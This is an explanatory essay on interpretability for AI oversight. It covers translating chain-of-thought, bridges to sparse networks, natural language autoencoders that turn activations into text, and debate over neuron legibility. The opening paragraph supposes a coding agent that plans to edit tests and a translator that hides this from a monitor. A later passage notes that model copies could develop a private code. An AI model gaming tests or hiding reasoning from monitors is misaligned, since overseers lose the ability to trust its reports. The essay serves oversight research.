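Oversight depends even more on the original reasoning. Suppose a coding agent writes in its chain of thought that it will edit the tests, and a translator turns its work into an argument that the code is correct. The translation leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. An overseer should keep the untranslated text and prefer a translator that isn't rewarded for being convincing.

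A separate translation does let a developer improve what users read without putting pressure on the solver's own text, which the monitor reads. The summaries that Baker and colleagues suggest showing to users have the same benefit.

The method also works only for tasks that have known correct answers to train on and solutions that can be justified in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. Similarly, when a bank rejects a loan applicant, nobody can prove that the applicant would have defaulted, so the applicant needs to know which facts the model actually used.

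### Translating the internals

To find out what a model actually used, researchers have to start from its activations. One approach is to connect an ordinary dense network to a weight-sparse one that people can trace. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained bridges that link the two networks at a series of matching points. At each point, an encoder converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder converts them back. During training, they also ran inputs through part of one network and then the rest of the other, and penalised any change in the predictions. If the bridge is accurate, a researcher can change one understandable value in the sparse network and make the corresponding change in the dense one.

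With bridges, the dense model still answers users' questions, so answering them takes no extra computation. But researchers still have to train the sparse network, and that training accounts for much of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in computation. This might be acceptable for a sparse network that covers one narrow behaviour. A bridge for a whole frontier model would need a sparse network far larger than any that researchers have trained and interpreted.

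Translating activations directly into text avoids the sparse network. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the list of numbers h from one layer at one position in the text and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

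‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original numbers and the recovered ones. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the reason for this indirect test: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't mark a description right or wrong.

The descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, meaning the squared error was 20% to 40% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. The text therefore leaves out some of what the model represents, and the score doesn't show whether the missing part matters.

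Still, the descriptions have already proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

In another test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. When they added enough of the difference, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but this worked only about half the time. The result is better evidence of faithfulness than a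 plausible description alone, because changing the supposed plan changed what the model wrote.

The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, one might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right. Claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true, so researchers look for repetition. The objective rewards neither truth nor readability, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, as a model could under Anwar and colleagues' information reward. Starting both copies on ordinary summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far has kept the text readable so far.

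Reading everything this way would take a lot of computation. If each description were 200 tokens long and the model wrote a 1,000-token answer (both numbers are invented), describing one layer at every position would take 200,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that needs much less computation, the J++ lens, which applies a single linear map at each layer to show which concepts the model is representing there. In their preliminary tests, it showed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, but it doesn't write out a full description.

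Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into this sort of tool than into explaining a network completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes this partly to the decline of written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that turning activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

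Not everyone in the field thinks networks need translating. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the tangled neurons in early image models came from ordinary design flaws. Improving the architecture of one such model, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost zero to 99–100%. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

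If this is right, much of the legible form is already there, without extra training or any loss of capability. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also only part of understanding a computation. The connections between neurons may be much harder to read, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found when they tried to describe individual weights in small dense models.
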